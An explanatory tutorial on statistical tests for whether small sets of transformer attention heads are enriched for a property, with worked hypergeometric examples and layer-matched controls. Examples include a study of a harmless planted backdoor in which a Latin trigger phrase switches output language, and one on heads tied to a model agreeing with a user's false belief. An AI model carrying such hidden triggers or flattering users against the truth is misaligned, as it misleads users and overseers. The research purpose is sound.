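# Testing whether a small group of neural network components is enriched for a property

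## What does it mean to say that a group of heads is enriched?

A group of neural network components is *enriched* for a property if the property is more common in the group than in the network as a whole. Interpretability researchers, who examine a network's internal parts to explain its outputs, often single out a few components and report that they are enriched for some property. The components are usually attention heads, and there are often fewer than ten of them, so one head more or less can change how strong the claim looks. According to *Inherited Heads* (2026), a paper on audio language models, showing that a chosen set of units beats a matched random set has become a standard form of evidence in the field.

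### Heads and their labels

The networks here are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a vector of numbers for each token position, and updates those vectors layer by layer. Each layer contains several attention heads. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the heads in a layer as working in parallel, each adding its own result to the vectors. A head's basic function is to move information from one token position to another, and its attention weights determine which positions it draws on.

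Researchers test whether a head matters by ablating it, which means removing or overwriting its output and seeing what changes. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe two common methods. One sets the output to zero. The other replaces it with its average over a dataset, which is less likely to push the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. They report that in 2019 Michel and colleagues zeroed the 144 heads of BERT, an early language model, one at a time and found that most contributed little.

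Researchers decide which heads count as "copying heads", normally by computing a score and then choosing a threshold. The best-known label of this kind is "induction head", which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines as a head that completes repeated sequences. If A B appeared earlier and A appears again, the head predicts B. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) score every head by giving the model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50. From each token in the repeat, they measure how much attention the head pays to the token that came right after it the first time. They average over 1,000 such sequences, scale the result to lie between 0 and 1, and count the top 2% of heads as induction heads.

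Other researchers use different cut-offs. *The heads hypothesis* (Pande, Budhraja and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of BERT-style heads that called a head "local" if it paid most attention to an adjacent token in at least 90% of cases, and "syntactic" if it beat a simple baseline by 10%. Whether such labels are reliable is a separate question. Calculating enrichment requires a yes or no for every head, and the researcher's cut-off determines how many get a yes. Under a top-2% rule, for example, 2% of the heads have the property in any network.

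### Where the groups come from

The simplest way to choose the group is to rank heads by some other score. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, a paper on a tool for browsing heads, observe that heads at the extremes of a metric often do something interpretable. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, ranked heads by how closely their outputs resembled human brain recordings from the same pattern-completion task, then looked at the top 20 in each of 17 models.

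Other groups come from a circuit, a subset of connected components that accounts for most of the network's performance on some task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used causal interventions to find 26 heads that GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, uses to identify the indirect object of a sentence. They sorted these heads into seven classes by role.

A clustering algorithm can sort the heads instead. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied how a protein language model detects repeated segments. Of the model's 1,152 heads, 149 repeatedly appeared in the circuit for that task. Clustering split these into groups of 99, 43 and 7, and the group of seven were the induction heads. This grouping is useful for describing the circuit, but it would make a poor test of enrichment for induction, because the induction score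 was one of the features used to form the groups.

### A worked example

A hypothetical network has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all, the same layout as GPT-2 small. A researcher scores every head for copying earlier tokens and labels the 18 that pass a threshold "copying heads". She also selects a group of five heads by a method that doesn't use the copying score, and three of the five are copying heads.

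| | In the group | Outside the group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying heads | 3 | 15 | 18 |
| Other heads | 2 | 124 | 126 |
| Total | 5 | 139 | 144 |

Three of the group's heads are in layer 5 and two are in layer 6. Each of these layers has 12 heads, 5 of which are copying heads. Together, the two layers contain 10 of the network's 18 copying heads, and the other ten layers contain the remaining 8.

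The usual summary of such a table is the enrichment ratio: the property's rate in the group divided by its baseline rate. The baseline rate is the share of heads with the property in the comparison pool, which consists of the heads that a random draw could have put in the group. Take the pool, provisionally, to be the whole network. Then:

enrichment ratio = (3/5) / (18/144) = 60% / 12.5% = 4.8

Put another way, five random heads would include 0.625 copying heads on average, and this group has 3.

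The division matters because a high rate in the group may only reflect a high rate among all heads. Pinier's team labelled heads by where their attention went: "repetition" heads favour symbols that recur in a sequence, and "novelty" heads favour the symbol that occurs only once. A head got a label if its attention profile correlated with a template above 0.50. On average, novelty heads made up 44.4% of the 20 most brain-like heads and 46.7% of all heads, a ratio of about 0.95. Repetition heads made up 22.6% of the top 20 and 17.5% of all heads, a ratio of about 1.3. In a group of 20, that excess is roughly one head per model, and Pinier and colleagues call it modest.

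A large ratio can also be weak evidence, because it doesn't measure how easily chance could produce the result. If the invented group had a single member and that member copied, the ratio would be 100% over 12.5%, or 8. A head picked at random would give the same ratio one time in eight.

### Null hypothesis, p-value, exchangeability

The null hypothesis, the statement under test, is that the method used to pick the five heads in the group was no more likely to pick a copying head than any other head.

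The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one the researcher observed. She observed three copying heads, so "at least as extreme" means three, four or five. In the hypergeometric test, this probability is exactly the share of all possible five-head sets that contain three or more copying heads. A small p-value means that such a result would be rare under the null hypothesis. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, though people often read it that way.

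The probability here comes from imagining that we redraw the group at random from the network's 144 heads while each head keeps its label. The heads themselves were not sampled, because the 144 heads are the entire network.

This kind of chance differs from the kind considered in a test on a single head. Pande and colleagues test each head against the null hypothesis that its average score across all input sentences is no higher than a threshold, and they give the head a role only if the p-value is below 0.05. Their test accounts for the uncertainty that comes from using a sample of sentences. A researcher could use it to confirm all 18 copying labels as precisely as she liked, and the group of five might still contain three copying heads by luck.

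An imagined redraw is fair only if the heads are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels would not change the probability of the data under the null hypothesis. Suppose we swap the labels of a copying head in layer 5 and a non-copying head in layer 2. If the method was equally likely to return any head in the network, the swap doesn't change the probability of getting a group with three copying heads. But if the method is more likely to pick heads from middle layers, the layer 5 head has a better chance of entering the group than the layer 2 head, whatever either head does. Moving the copying label to layer 2 then makes a group rich in copying heads less likely, so these two heads are not exchangeable, although two heads within layer 5 may still be.

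The p-value can therefore be misleading even when the calculation is exact. This is a real concern in the worked example, because all five heads are in the two layers where copying is common.

### Excess, origin and cause

Suppose the p-value does come out small. It is tempting to conclude that the five heads form a copying mechanism. That conclusion runs together three claims that need different evidence:

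- the group contains more copying heads than random heads would (excess);
- the way the group came about explains why it does (origin);
- the heads causally do what the label says (cause).

An enrichment test addresses the excess, and only relative to a stated comparison pool.

Yin and Steinhardt's study of 12 language models is a good case for seeing the three apart, because it has evidence on each. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact encoding of a task that the prompt demonstrates by examples. On excess, function-vector heads scored high for induction, at around the 90th to 95th percentile of all heads in most models. (The labels mostly hid this. With the top 2% as the cut-off for both types, seven of the 12 models had no head that was both.)

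Yin and Steinhardt followed the heads through training and found that many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, while the reverse never happened. Counting heads in the finished network could not have revealed this. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction helps a network learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

Ablation suggests that learning tasks from examples depends more on function-vector heads than on induction heads. Ablating induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads reduced accuracy on this kind of learning about as little as random ablation did, at least in models above a billion parameters. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads reduced it severely. A reader who knew only that the function-vector heads were rich in induction behaviour could easily have guessed that induction was responsible. Induction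 heads mattered more on another measure, how much better the model predicts late tokens in a text than early ones. In models above 345 million parameters, removing them did more harm on that measure than removing function-vector heads, so a causal claim needs to name the behaviour it is about.

It is hard to check why a group is enriched. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) studies a model with 192 heads in which all five detected induction heads are in layer 12. It hypothesises that the architecture forces them together, because the attention heads in each layer work from a shared compressed representation. That may be right, but something else in training could have produced the same concentration. The invented group could be enriched for a more mundane reason. If the method favours layers 5 and 6 at all, the group will collect copying heads because they are in those layers.

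A label usually describes where a head's attention goes, but attention can follow a clear pattern without the network depending on it. Pinier and colleagues warn that their names describe attention profiles, not established functions, and their ablations support this. When they removed the 30% of heads that best matched the novelty template, the models were on average about 14 percentage points more accurate than when they removed the same number of random heads.

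Removing a group of heads can damage a model's performance on a task even if the heads don't do what their label says. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026), a single-author preprint, examined five heads that one model needed for adding and subtracting clock times. Ablating them hurt that task far more than any other task tested, and restoring the leading head's normal activity on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. But the head did not transfer the choice of operation between prompts. Moving its activity from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, while activity from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338. The head was therefore carrying something about the prompt in general. The full set of controls covers only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, so we can conclude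 little about other heads from this example.

### Why the groups are small

A network has a fixed number of heads, ranging from 48 to 1,200 in the 12 models Yin and Steinhardt studied. The top 2% of a 144-head network is about three heads. The groups of interest are small even in large networks. Quirke cites earlier work in which one to five heads were enough for particular capabilities, and his own screen found a five-head set that selectively affected one type of task in 13 of 18 combinations of model and task. The 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit average fewer than four per class. In the same model, *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) reports four candidates for heads that test whether a token has appeared before, though its authors later reclassified one of them.

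An interpretability researcher can't enlarge a small group of heads the way a medical researcher can recruit more patients. Running more text through the model makes every head's score more precise but adds no heads to the group. Group membership can also change. The indirect-object circuit had three duplicate-token heads, and Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) replaced one of them when they scored the heads again in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*. In the invented group, if one of the three copying heads lost its label, 17 copying heads would remain in the network, the group's rate would drop from 60% to 40%, and the enrichment ratio would drop from 4.8 to about 3.4.

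## How likely is the observed count by chance?

If the comparison pool is the whole network, the p-value is the fraction of all possible five-head sets that contain at least three copying heads.

### Counting the groups

The number of ways to choose b items from a items, ignoring order, is C(a, b) = a! / (b! × (a − b)!). A network of 144 heads therefore has C(144, 5) = 481,008,528 five-head sets.

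To build a set with exactly three copying heads, we choose three of the 18 copying heads, for which there are C(18, 3) = 816 ways, and two of the 126 other heads, for which there are C(126, 2) = 7,875 ways. Any choice of copying heads can go with any choice of the others, so we multiply the two numbers. Sets with four copying heads number 3,060 × 126, and sets with five number 8,568. Adding these up:

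p = (816 × 7,875 + 3,060 × 126 + 8,568) / 481,008,528 = 0.014

About one random group in 70 would contain at least three copying heads.

The general version has N heads in the pool, K of them with the property, a group of n heads, and x heads in the group with the property:

P(X ≥ x) = sum of C(K, i) × C(N − K, n − i) / C(N, n), for i from x up to the smaller of K and n

This probability is the upper tail of the hypergeometric distribution. It is the same whether the group or the set of heads with the property is drawn at random. Keeping the group of five fixed, drawing 18 heads at random to be the copying heads, and counting how many fall in the group also gives 0.014.

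Fisher's exact test treats the row totals (18 and 126) and column totals (5 and 139) of the two-by-two table as fixed. The number of copying heads in the group then determines the other three cells, so the probability of a table is the hypergeometric probability of that number. A one-sided Fisher test for enrichment is therefore the same as the hypergeometric test.

Biologists have used this calculation for decades in over-representation analysis. They start with a list of genes, typically those whose activity differs between diseased and healthy tissue, and test whether genes with a particular known function are unusually common in it. *A Fisher's exact test justification of the TF-IDF term-weighting scheme* (Sheridan, Ahmed and Farooque, 2025) cites a survey that collected over 100 such methods and tools. The analysis is still among the most widely used ways to interpret gene-expression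 data, according to *Automated Enrichment Analysis with GraphRAG* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

The two names for one test have caused confusion. The paper that introduced the gene-list tool *GOToolBox* claimed that Fisher's test is less powerful than the hypergeometric test. *Enrichment or depletion of a GO category within a class of genes* (Rivals, Personnaz and colleagues, 2007) reviewed more than 20 such tools and explained why claims like this can't be right. It also reported that GOToolBox gave different results for its "hypergeometric" and "Fisher" options, which should have agreed exactly.

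### Approximations

A common shortcut is the binomial distribution, which treats the group as five independent picks, each with a 12.5% chance of being a copying head. It gives a p-value of 0.016. The binomial describes drawing with replacement, so the same head could be picked more than once. In a real group, heads can't repeat. If the first pick is a copying head, only 17 of the remaining 143 heads are copying heads, and the chance for the next pick drops to 11.9%.

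That drop hardly matters when the group is five heads out of 144, but it matters a lot when the group is a large part of the pool. Rivals and colleagues give an example with 20 genes, of which seven are in the group, six have the property and four are in both. The exact p-value is 0.078, while the binomial gives 0.126. A computer does the exact calculation instantly, so there is little reason to use the binomial here.

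Approximations based on the normal distribution are much worse. The standard two-proportion test compares 3/5 with 15/139 and gives z = 3.27, for a one-sided p-value of about 0.0005. The correct value is 26 times larger. The chi-squared test uses the square of the same z and gives a p-value of about 0.001. It also can't distinguish enrichment from depletion, as Rivals and colleagues point out, because both make the statistic large.

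The normal approximation fails here because the distribution is lopsided. A random group contains 0.625 copying heads on average, and more than half of random groups contain none. A bell curve with the same mean and spread puts far too little probability on counts of three and above. A common textbook rule is to use tests based on this approximation only when the expected count is at least five, and a group of five heads would meet that requirement only if every head in the network had the property.

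### Only six possible p-values

A group of five can contain zero to five copying heads, so the test has only six possible results.

| Copying heads in the group | Number of such groups | Probability | p-value | Mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 244,222,650 | 0.508 | 1 | 0.746 |
| 1 | 180,164,250 | 0.375 | 0.492 | 0.305 |
| 2 | 49,801,500 | 0.104 | 0.118 | 0.066 |
| 3 | 6,426,000 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.0075 |
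| 4 | 385,560 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 0.0004 |
| 5 | 8,568 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 0.00001 |

The p-value is 0.118 for two copying heads and 0.014 for three, and no value in between is possible. A researcher who rejects the null hypothesis when p is below 0.05 will therefore reject it only at three or more, which random groups reach 1.4% of the time. This makes the test stricter than its stated 5% level and more likely to miss real enrichment.

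The mid-p correction makes the test less strict by counting only half the probability of the observed result. For three copying heads, the p-value becomes the probability of four or five plus half the probability of three, which is 0.0075. The correction doesn't change which results in this table are significant at the 5% level, but in the 20-gene example it lowers the p-value from 0.078 to 0.042. With the correction, the false-positive rate can exceed 5%, though Rivals and colleagues note that it rarely does so by much. A researcher who switches to mid-p after seeing 0.078 is choosing the method based on the result it gives.

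The p-values here are one-sided, so they include only results with at least as many copying heads as the group has. A one-sided test is reasonable if the researcher was looking for enrichment before she saw the count. If she would also have reported a striking shortage of copying heads, she should use a two-sided test. Rivals and colleagues think a two-sided test is usually right for gene lists, where both enrichment and depletion are of interest.

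Different ways of computing a two-sided p-value give different results when the distribution is lopsided. Doubling the one-sided value gives 0.028 here. Adding up the probabilities of all counts no more likely than the observed one gives 0.014, the same as the one-sided value, because no count below three is that improbable. Rivals and colleagues favour doubling with the mid-p correction, which gives 0.015. They also complain that gene-list tools often don't specify which version they compute. A paper on attention heads should specify which one it uses.

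In the invented network, though, a two-sided test of five heads could never detect a shortage of copying heads, because about half of all random groups of five have none.

In smaller groups, even fewer of the possible counts are significant. A single copying head has a p-value of 18/144 = 0.125, so no single head can be significant at this baseline rate, however clearly it copies. Two copying heads out of two would have a p-value of (18 × 17) / (144 × 143) = 0.015, nearly the same as three out of five, although the enrichment ratio would be 8 instead of 4.8.

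### An interval for the rate

A p-value of 0.014 is evidence against the null hypothesis, but it doesn't measure how strong the enrichment is. For that we need a range of plausible values for the enrichment.

If the selection method picks copying heads at some unknown rate and the five picks are independent, the group's 60% is an estimate of that rate. A confidence interval shows how far off the estimate might be. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true rate in 95% of repetitions.

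The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called "exact", takes its limits from binomial tail probabilities. Its lower limit is the rate at which three or more copying heads would turn up 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer would. For three copying heads out of five, the limits are 15% and 95%. The researcher labelled every head in the network, so the baseline rate of 12.5% has no sampling error. She can therefore divide both limits by it to get an interval of about 1.2 to 7.6 for the enrichment ratio.

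That range runs from a method that barely favours copying heads to one that picks almost nothing else. With only five heads, the figure of 4.8 times the baseline rate is closer to a guess than a measurement. Even this interval may be too narrow, because it assumes the picks are independent. If the method tends to return heads that resemble one another, five heads provide less information than five independent draws would.

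Many textbooks teach a simpler formula, the Wald interval, which is the observed rate p plus or minus 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) for a group of size n. For three out of five, it runs from 17% to an impossible 103%. The interval also misses the true rate too often, which is a worse problem and harder to spot. If the true rate were the baseline 12.5%, the Wald interval from a group of five would contain it only 47% of the time, mostly because a group with no copying heads gives an interval of zero width at 0%.

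A larger sample doesn't reliably make the Wald interval more accurate. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that when the true rate is 50%, the nominal 95% interval contains it 95.1% of the time with 17 observations but only 91.9% of the time with 40, even though 40 observations meet the usual textbook conditions. They recommend against using the Wald interval. For samples of 40 or fewer, they suggest the Wilson interval or the Jeffreys interval, which is similar but derived from Bayesian statistics.

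With z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The Wilson interval pulls the centre towards 50% and stays between 0% and 100%. For three out of five, it runs from 23% to 88%, which gives an enrichment ratio of about 1.8 to 7.1. It is narrower than the Clopper–Pearson interval because its coverage can fall below 95% at some true rates, whereas Clopper–Pearson guarantees at least 95% at every rate. Either is defensible for a handful of heads if the paper states which one it uses, but Clopper–Pearson is safer when a claim depends on the lower limit. A bootstrap is another option, but resampling only five heads has its own problems.

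Some papers report an odds ratio instead of an enrichment ratio. The odds of copying are 3 to 2 inside the group and 15 to 124 outside it, so the odds ratio is (3/2) / (15/124) = 12.4. This makes the enrichment look much stronger than the enrichment ratio of 4.8 does, though both describe the same data. The enrichment ratio can't exceed 8 at this baseline rate, whereas the odds ratio has no upper limit and is infinite if every head in the group copies. Reading 12.4 as "12 times as common" would overstate the result.

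### Overlap between two sets of heads

Researchers often rank all heads by two different scores, take the top k from each ranking, and report how many heads are in both sets. The same formula applies with K = n = k if we treat one set as the group and the other as the heads with the property.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) used the test on language models with a harmless backdoor, in which a three-word Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French or German. They looked for the ten heads that carried the most information about the trigger and the ten that carried the most about the output language in ordinary text. To score a head, they replaced its activity in one run with its average activity under the contrasting condition, then measured how much the model's prediction changed.

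They report the overlap as a Jaccard index, the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads in the two sets together. For two sets of ten with x shared heads, the index is x / (20 − x), so their values of 0.18 to 0.43 correspond to three to six shared heads. They give a p-value below 10⁻⁶ for five shared heads. This is consistent with the formula, which gives a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ in a network of 512 heads and lower probabilities in larger networks. Three shared heads, the weakest overlap, would have a probability of about 0.0006 in the same 512-head network.

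The paper's formula for the probability of exactly x shared heads contains a misprint. The denominator is the number of ways to choose x heads from the network, but it should be the number of ways to choose ten. For x = 0, the printed denominator equals 1, and the formula gives a "probability" of no overlap above 10²⁰ in a 512-head network. The formulas for the expected Jaccard index and the p-value have the correct denominator, so the misprint doesn't undermine the results.

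Lasnier and colleagues convert a Jaccard index back into a count by rounding the result down. This works for the exact index, but starting from the rounded value of 0.33 gives 4.96, which rounds down to four shared heads instead of five. It's safer to report the count itself.

Another easy mistake is to compute the probability of *more than* x shared heads instead of *at least* x. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compares the ten heads that matter most when a prompt contradicts what a model has learned, before and after the model was trained to follow instructions. For the same Qwen model, it gives a p-value of 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ for nine shared heads in one table and for eight in another. With the model's 576 heads, that figure is correct for nine or more, but the probability of eight or more is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵, over a thousand times larger.

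Both numbers are so small that the mistake doesn't change the conclusion, but it might in a small group. In the worked example, the same mistake would turn 0.014 into 0.0008. Statistical software often returns the probability of more than x, so to get the probability of "at least three", the researcher has to enter two.

Tied scores can also produce overlap that comes only from the tie-breaking rule. If many heads have the same score and the program breaks ties by a fixed rule, such as taking the lowest-numbered head, both top-ten lists will fill up with the same heads. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) describes this happening in a comparison of two versions of a model. The overlap looked high under a fixed rule, but the Jaccard index fell to about 0.03 when ties were broken at random.

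A correctly calculated probability may not answer the question of interest. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) ranks heads by how strongly they respond when a model is pressed to agree with a user's false belief, and separately by how strongly they respond to false statements on their own. It compares the top k heads from each ranking, where k is the square root of the number of heads, rounded up, so that chance alone would produce about one shared head. In a model with 208 heads, 13 of the top 15 were the same. The probability of this overlap between random sets is roughly 7 × 10⁻¹⁷.

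Pandey also ran a control in which the second task no longer involved judging correctness. Five of the 15 heads were still shared, which is also significant by the hypergeometric test (p ≈ 0.002). Some heads evidently score highly on many tasks, so two rankings can overlap far more than random sets do even if the tasks have nothing specific in common. The drop from 13 shared heads to five is better evidence for Pandey's claim than the tiny p-value for 13 shared heads, because it compares the overlap with what another task produces.

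## Which heads should the group be compared with?

The p-value of 0.014 comes from comparing the group with five-head sets from anywhere in the network. But the group's heads are all in layers 5 and 6, where copying is common. Random sets from those two layers would contain more copying heads, so the group would look less unusual compared with them.

### Redrawing within the same layers

To see how much less unusual the group is, we can compare it with layer-matched random sets, each made by randomly drawing three heads from layer 5 and two from layer 6. There are C(12, 3) = 220 ways to choose the three heads and C(12, 2) = 66 ways to choose the two, so there are 220 × 66 = 14,520 possible sets.

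Each layer has 5 copying heads and 7 others. The number of ways to get each count of copying heads is:

| Copying heads chosen | Layer 5 (three heads) | Layer 6 (two heads) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 21 |
| 1 | 105 | 35 |
| 2 | 70 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | impossible |
| Total | 220 | 66 |

The 70, for example, is the C(5, 2) = 10 ways to choose two copying heads times the 7 ways to choose the remaining head. A set can reach three or more copying heads in three ways:

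- three from layer 5 and any pair from layer 6: 10 × 66 = 660
- two from layer 5 and at least one from layer 6: 70 × (35 + 10) = 3,150
- one from layer 5 and two from layer 6: 105 × 10 = 1,050

p = (660 + 3,150 + 1,050) / 14,520 = 4,860 / 14,520 = 0.33

One in three layer-matched sets contains at least as many copying heads as the group. Layer-matched sets contain 2.08 copying heads on average, compared with 0.625 for sets drawn from the whole network.

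The enrichment ratio of 4.8 is the product of two ratios. Copying heads are 3.33 times as common in layers 5 and 6 as in the whole network (41.7% against 12.5%), and 1.44 times as common in the group as in those layers (60% against 41.7%). Most of the enrichment therefore comes from the group's location in layers 5 and 6.

Both p-values are correct, and which one matters depends on the claim. If the researcher wants a shortlist of heads to inspect by hand for copying, the relevant p-value is 0.014. Her method gives a better shortlist than picking five heads at random, and she may not care that it does so by favouring two layers. If she claims instead that her method detects something about individual copying heads, the relevant p-value is 0.33, and she has no good evidence for the claim.

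She doesn't have good evidence against it either. Within these layers, four copying heads out of five would still have a p-value of 0.08. Only five out of five would be significant at the 5% level (p = 0.007).

### Overlap between audio heads and text heads

The same issue arises when researchers count the heads that two sets share. *Inherited Heads*, a single-author preprint, studies three models that accept audio. Each model gets a recording of six people speaking in turn and must describe what one of them talks about. Without help, the models described the right speaker in 6% to 16% of trials, no better than guessing.

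The 100 selected heads were those that gave the largest share of their audio attention to the speaker in question. Adding a constant to these heads' attention scores steered them towards a chosen speaker, and the models then described that speaker on 90.7% to 99.0% of trials.

Next, the author ranked the heads of the text-only model behind each audio model, using a written version of the task. (Qwen2-Audio has no such model available, so a relative with the same layout stood in.) The top 100 heads for text had most of their positions in common with the top 100 for audio:

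| Model | Heads in the model | Shared heads | k²/N | Layer-matched average | Layer-matched 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 1,024 | 66 | 9.8 | 24.5 | 30 |
| Ultravox | 1,024 | 71 | 9.8 | 19.9 | 26 |
| SALMONN | 1,600 | 74 | 6.3 | 19.5 | 25 |

The k²/N column is the average overlap between two random sets of k heads in a network of N heads. It is too low a baseline here because both sets cluster in the middle layers. To get the layer-matched average, we multiply the two sets' head counts in each layer, divide by the number of heads in that layer, and add up the results. For example, if both sets were spread evenly over the same half of the layers, the layer-matched average would be twice k²/N.

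The observed overlaps are far above both baselines, so the finding holds. But on Qwen2-Audio, the overlap falls from almost 7 times chance to 2.7 times when the baseline accounts for layers. In a model like this, an overlap of 20 heads between two sets would seem meaningful compared with k²/N, even though the heads' layers alone would explain it.

In the audio models, the text-chosen heads also steered the description to the chosen speaker on 95.0%, 85.0% and 80.8% of trials, compared with 12.5%, 45.0% and 15.0% for a hundred random heads from the same range of layers. The random heads were not matched to the text-chosen heads on the number in each layer, and each model had only one random set.

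### Which heads could have been in the group?

Sometimes the selection method determines the pool. If the researcher had scored only the heads in layers 5 and 6, the other 120 heads could not have entered the group, so they should not be in the pool. The pool would be 24 heads, 10 of them copying heads, and the ordinary hypergeometric test would give p = 0.33. This is almost the same as the layer-matched result because the two layers have the same share of copying heads.

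Biologists make this choice when they pick the background list for a gene-list test. A gene the experiment never measured can't appear in the results, so it doesn't belong in the background. *On the influence of several factors on pathway enrichment analysis*, a review of such tests, describes the usual comparison as one with the other genes in the experiment, a smaller set than all known genes.

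The pool for an enrichment test should include the group's own heads, because under the null hypothesis the observed group is one of the sets that chance could have produced. Controls in ablation experiments normally exclude the heads under test. Excluding them here would leave a pool of 139 heads, 15 of which copy, and would lower the p-value from 0.014 to 0.009 without justification.

In an ablation or steering experiment, a control can test something different depending on whether it includes or excludes the selected heads. In *Inherited Heads*, for example, steering Ultravox with only the 71 heads shared between audio and text succeeded on 95.0% of trials. Five layer-matched sets of 71 heads from outside the audio top 100 reached 15.0% to 40.8%, so the shared heads are clearly better than ordinary heads in the same layers. But random sets of 71 from inside the top 100 did almost as well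 as the shared heads, averaging 91.7%, so it remains open whether being shared with the text model makes a difference.

Even the inside control is imperfect, because only 29 of the 100 heads are unshared. Any control of 71 heads drawn from the 100 must therefore include at least 42 shared ones.

### What else can be matched?

Layer is the usual attribute to match because many properties vary with depth. Pinier and colleagues found that removing novelty heads did less damage than removing random heads. They matched the random heads only in number, so the difference could partly reflect which layers the novelty heads are in. They note that layer-matched controls would help to separate the effect of which heads are removed from the effect of their location.

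**Attention mass** is the amount of attention that a head pays to some part of the input, such as an image. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) selected 12 sets of 100 heads in a model that reads images and text, using a different version of an attention score for each set. They blocked each set's attention to the image and measured the drop in the model's probability for the right answer. For two of the sets, the drop was 17 to 19 standard deviations above the average for 250 layer-matched random sets.

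The selected heads attended to images three to six times as much as the random heads, so perhaps any heads that attend strongly to images would have had the same effect. Kadir and Sonntag tested this by matching the random sets to the selected heads on attention mass as well as layer, and all the effects remained. Blocking the 100 heads with the most image attention also had almost no effect.

The extra matching mattered more in their other test, which forced the heads to attend to one region of the image. None of the 12 sets steered the answer significantly better than its layer-matched controls. When the controls were also matched on attention mass, four sets did better than all 20 of their controls. Kadir and Sonntag give this result little weight because the controls varied widely. They recommend comparing against many random sets matched on both layer and attention mass.

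Attention mass can also be confounded with depth, which made high attention mass look harmful in *Inherited Heads*. The half of Ultravox's top 100 heads with less attention to the audio steered the model on 85.0% of trials, against 64.7% for the other half, but the two halves were at different depths. Halves matched on depth steered the model on 68.7% and 67.7% of trials.

A head's **output-weight norm** measures how strongly it can write to the network's vectors, and its **activation size** measures how large its activity is in practice. Ablating a head with a large output may do damage whatever the head computes. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) ablated one head in a language model and found 2.8 times as much damage as from ablating controls with similar activation size, but only 1.2 times as much as from ablating controls with a similar output-weight norm.

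The same preprint shows how a whole-network claim can differ from a within-layer claim. It reports an enrichment pattern for heads with high text-copying scores across a six-layer slice of 192 heads. But among the 32 heads in the layer that mattered most, those with higher text-copying scores did less damage when ablated (rank correlation 0.37, p = 0.039). The preprint therefore limits its claim to the slice.

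**Key-value groups** matter in newer models, where several heads in a layer often share the weights that produce their "keys" and "values". Keys and values determine what each token makes available to the tokens that attend to it. Heads that share them form a key-value group and are more alike than heads from different groups. *ObserverBench* (2026) matched each of its eight selected heads with a control from the same layer and group that had similar attention and output size. Ablating the selected heads had a much larger effect than ablating the controls.

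*ObserverBench* also chose controls with low induction scores. That is reasonable in an ablation experiment, but it would invalidate an enrichment test for induction, because choosing controls that lack the property guarantees a low baseline rate.

Matching heads on one attribute can leave them unmatched on another. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) compared training a selected set of heads with training heads from any layer that had similar attention mass. The matched heads were spread over more key-value groups, so training them changed more of the model's weights. Training them still worked no better than training layer-matched random heads in three of four comparisons. In the fourth, it closed about 40% of the gap to the selected heads.

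### Matching away the effect

Matching the comparison sets to the group on every characteristic can remove the effect being tested. Suppose all 12 heads in one layer were copying heads and the group came entirely from that layer. Every comparison set matched by layer would then also contain only copying heads, so the p-value would be 1 no matter how good the method was at finding them.

The worked example could be a milder case of this. The method may favour layers 5 and 6 because it detects copying, which mostly happens there. Layer matching would then wrongly treat most of the method's success as a coincidence of location. But if the method favours middle layers for an unrelated reason, such as larger activations, layer matching is the right correction. We can't tell from the count of three out of five which explanation is right.

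A researcher should match on attributes that could offer a rival explanation, but not on those that are part of the property or result from it. Matching the invented group on attention to earlier copies of the current token would be a mistake, because that attention is close to the definition of a copying head. Output-weight norm is harder to judge. The head with the 1.2 ratio in *Borrowed Geometry* might matter only because its output is large, or training might have given it large output weights because its function was useful.

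Some attributes are impossible to match. *Inherited Heads* points out that no control group can match the top 100 heads on selection score, because those are the 100 heads with the highest scores. When it's debatable which attributes to match, I'd rather see both the whole-network and the matched results than one p-value from the most elaborate control.

### When a layer runs out of heads

Layer matching needs enough unselected heads in each layer, and a large group can leave too few. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Thought Anchors* when studying "receiver heads", which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences in a model's written reasoning. The model has 48 layers of 40 heads, and receiver heads are more common in the late layers. For each receiver head they ablated, they ablated a random non-receiver head from the same layer as a control.

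This worked for 128 and 256 heads. At 512 heads, more than half of the heads in some late layers were receiver heads, which left too few others to serve as controls. In those layers, Bogdan and colleagues used the heads with the lowest receiver scores as controls, including some receiver heads. For example, if 24 of a layer's 40 heads were receivers, the 24 controls would be the 16 other heads and 8 of the receivers, and those 8 would be ablated in both conditions.

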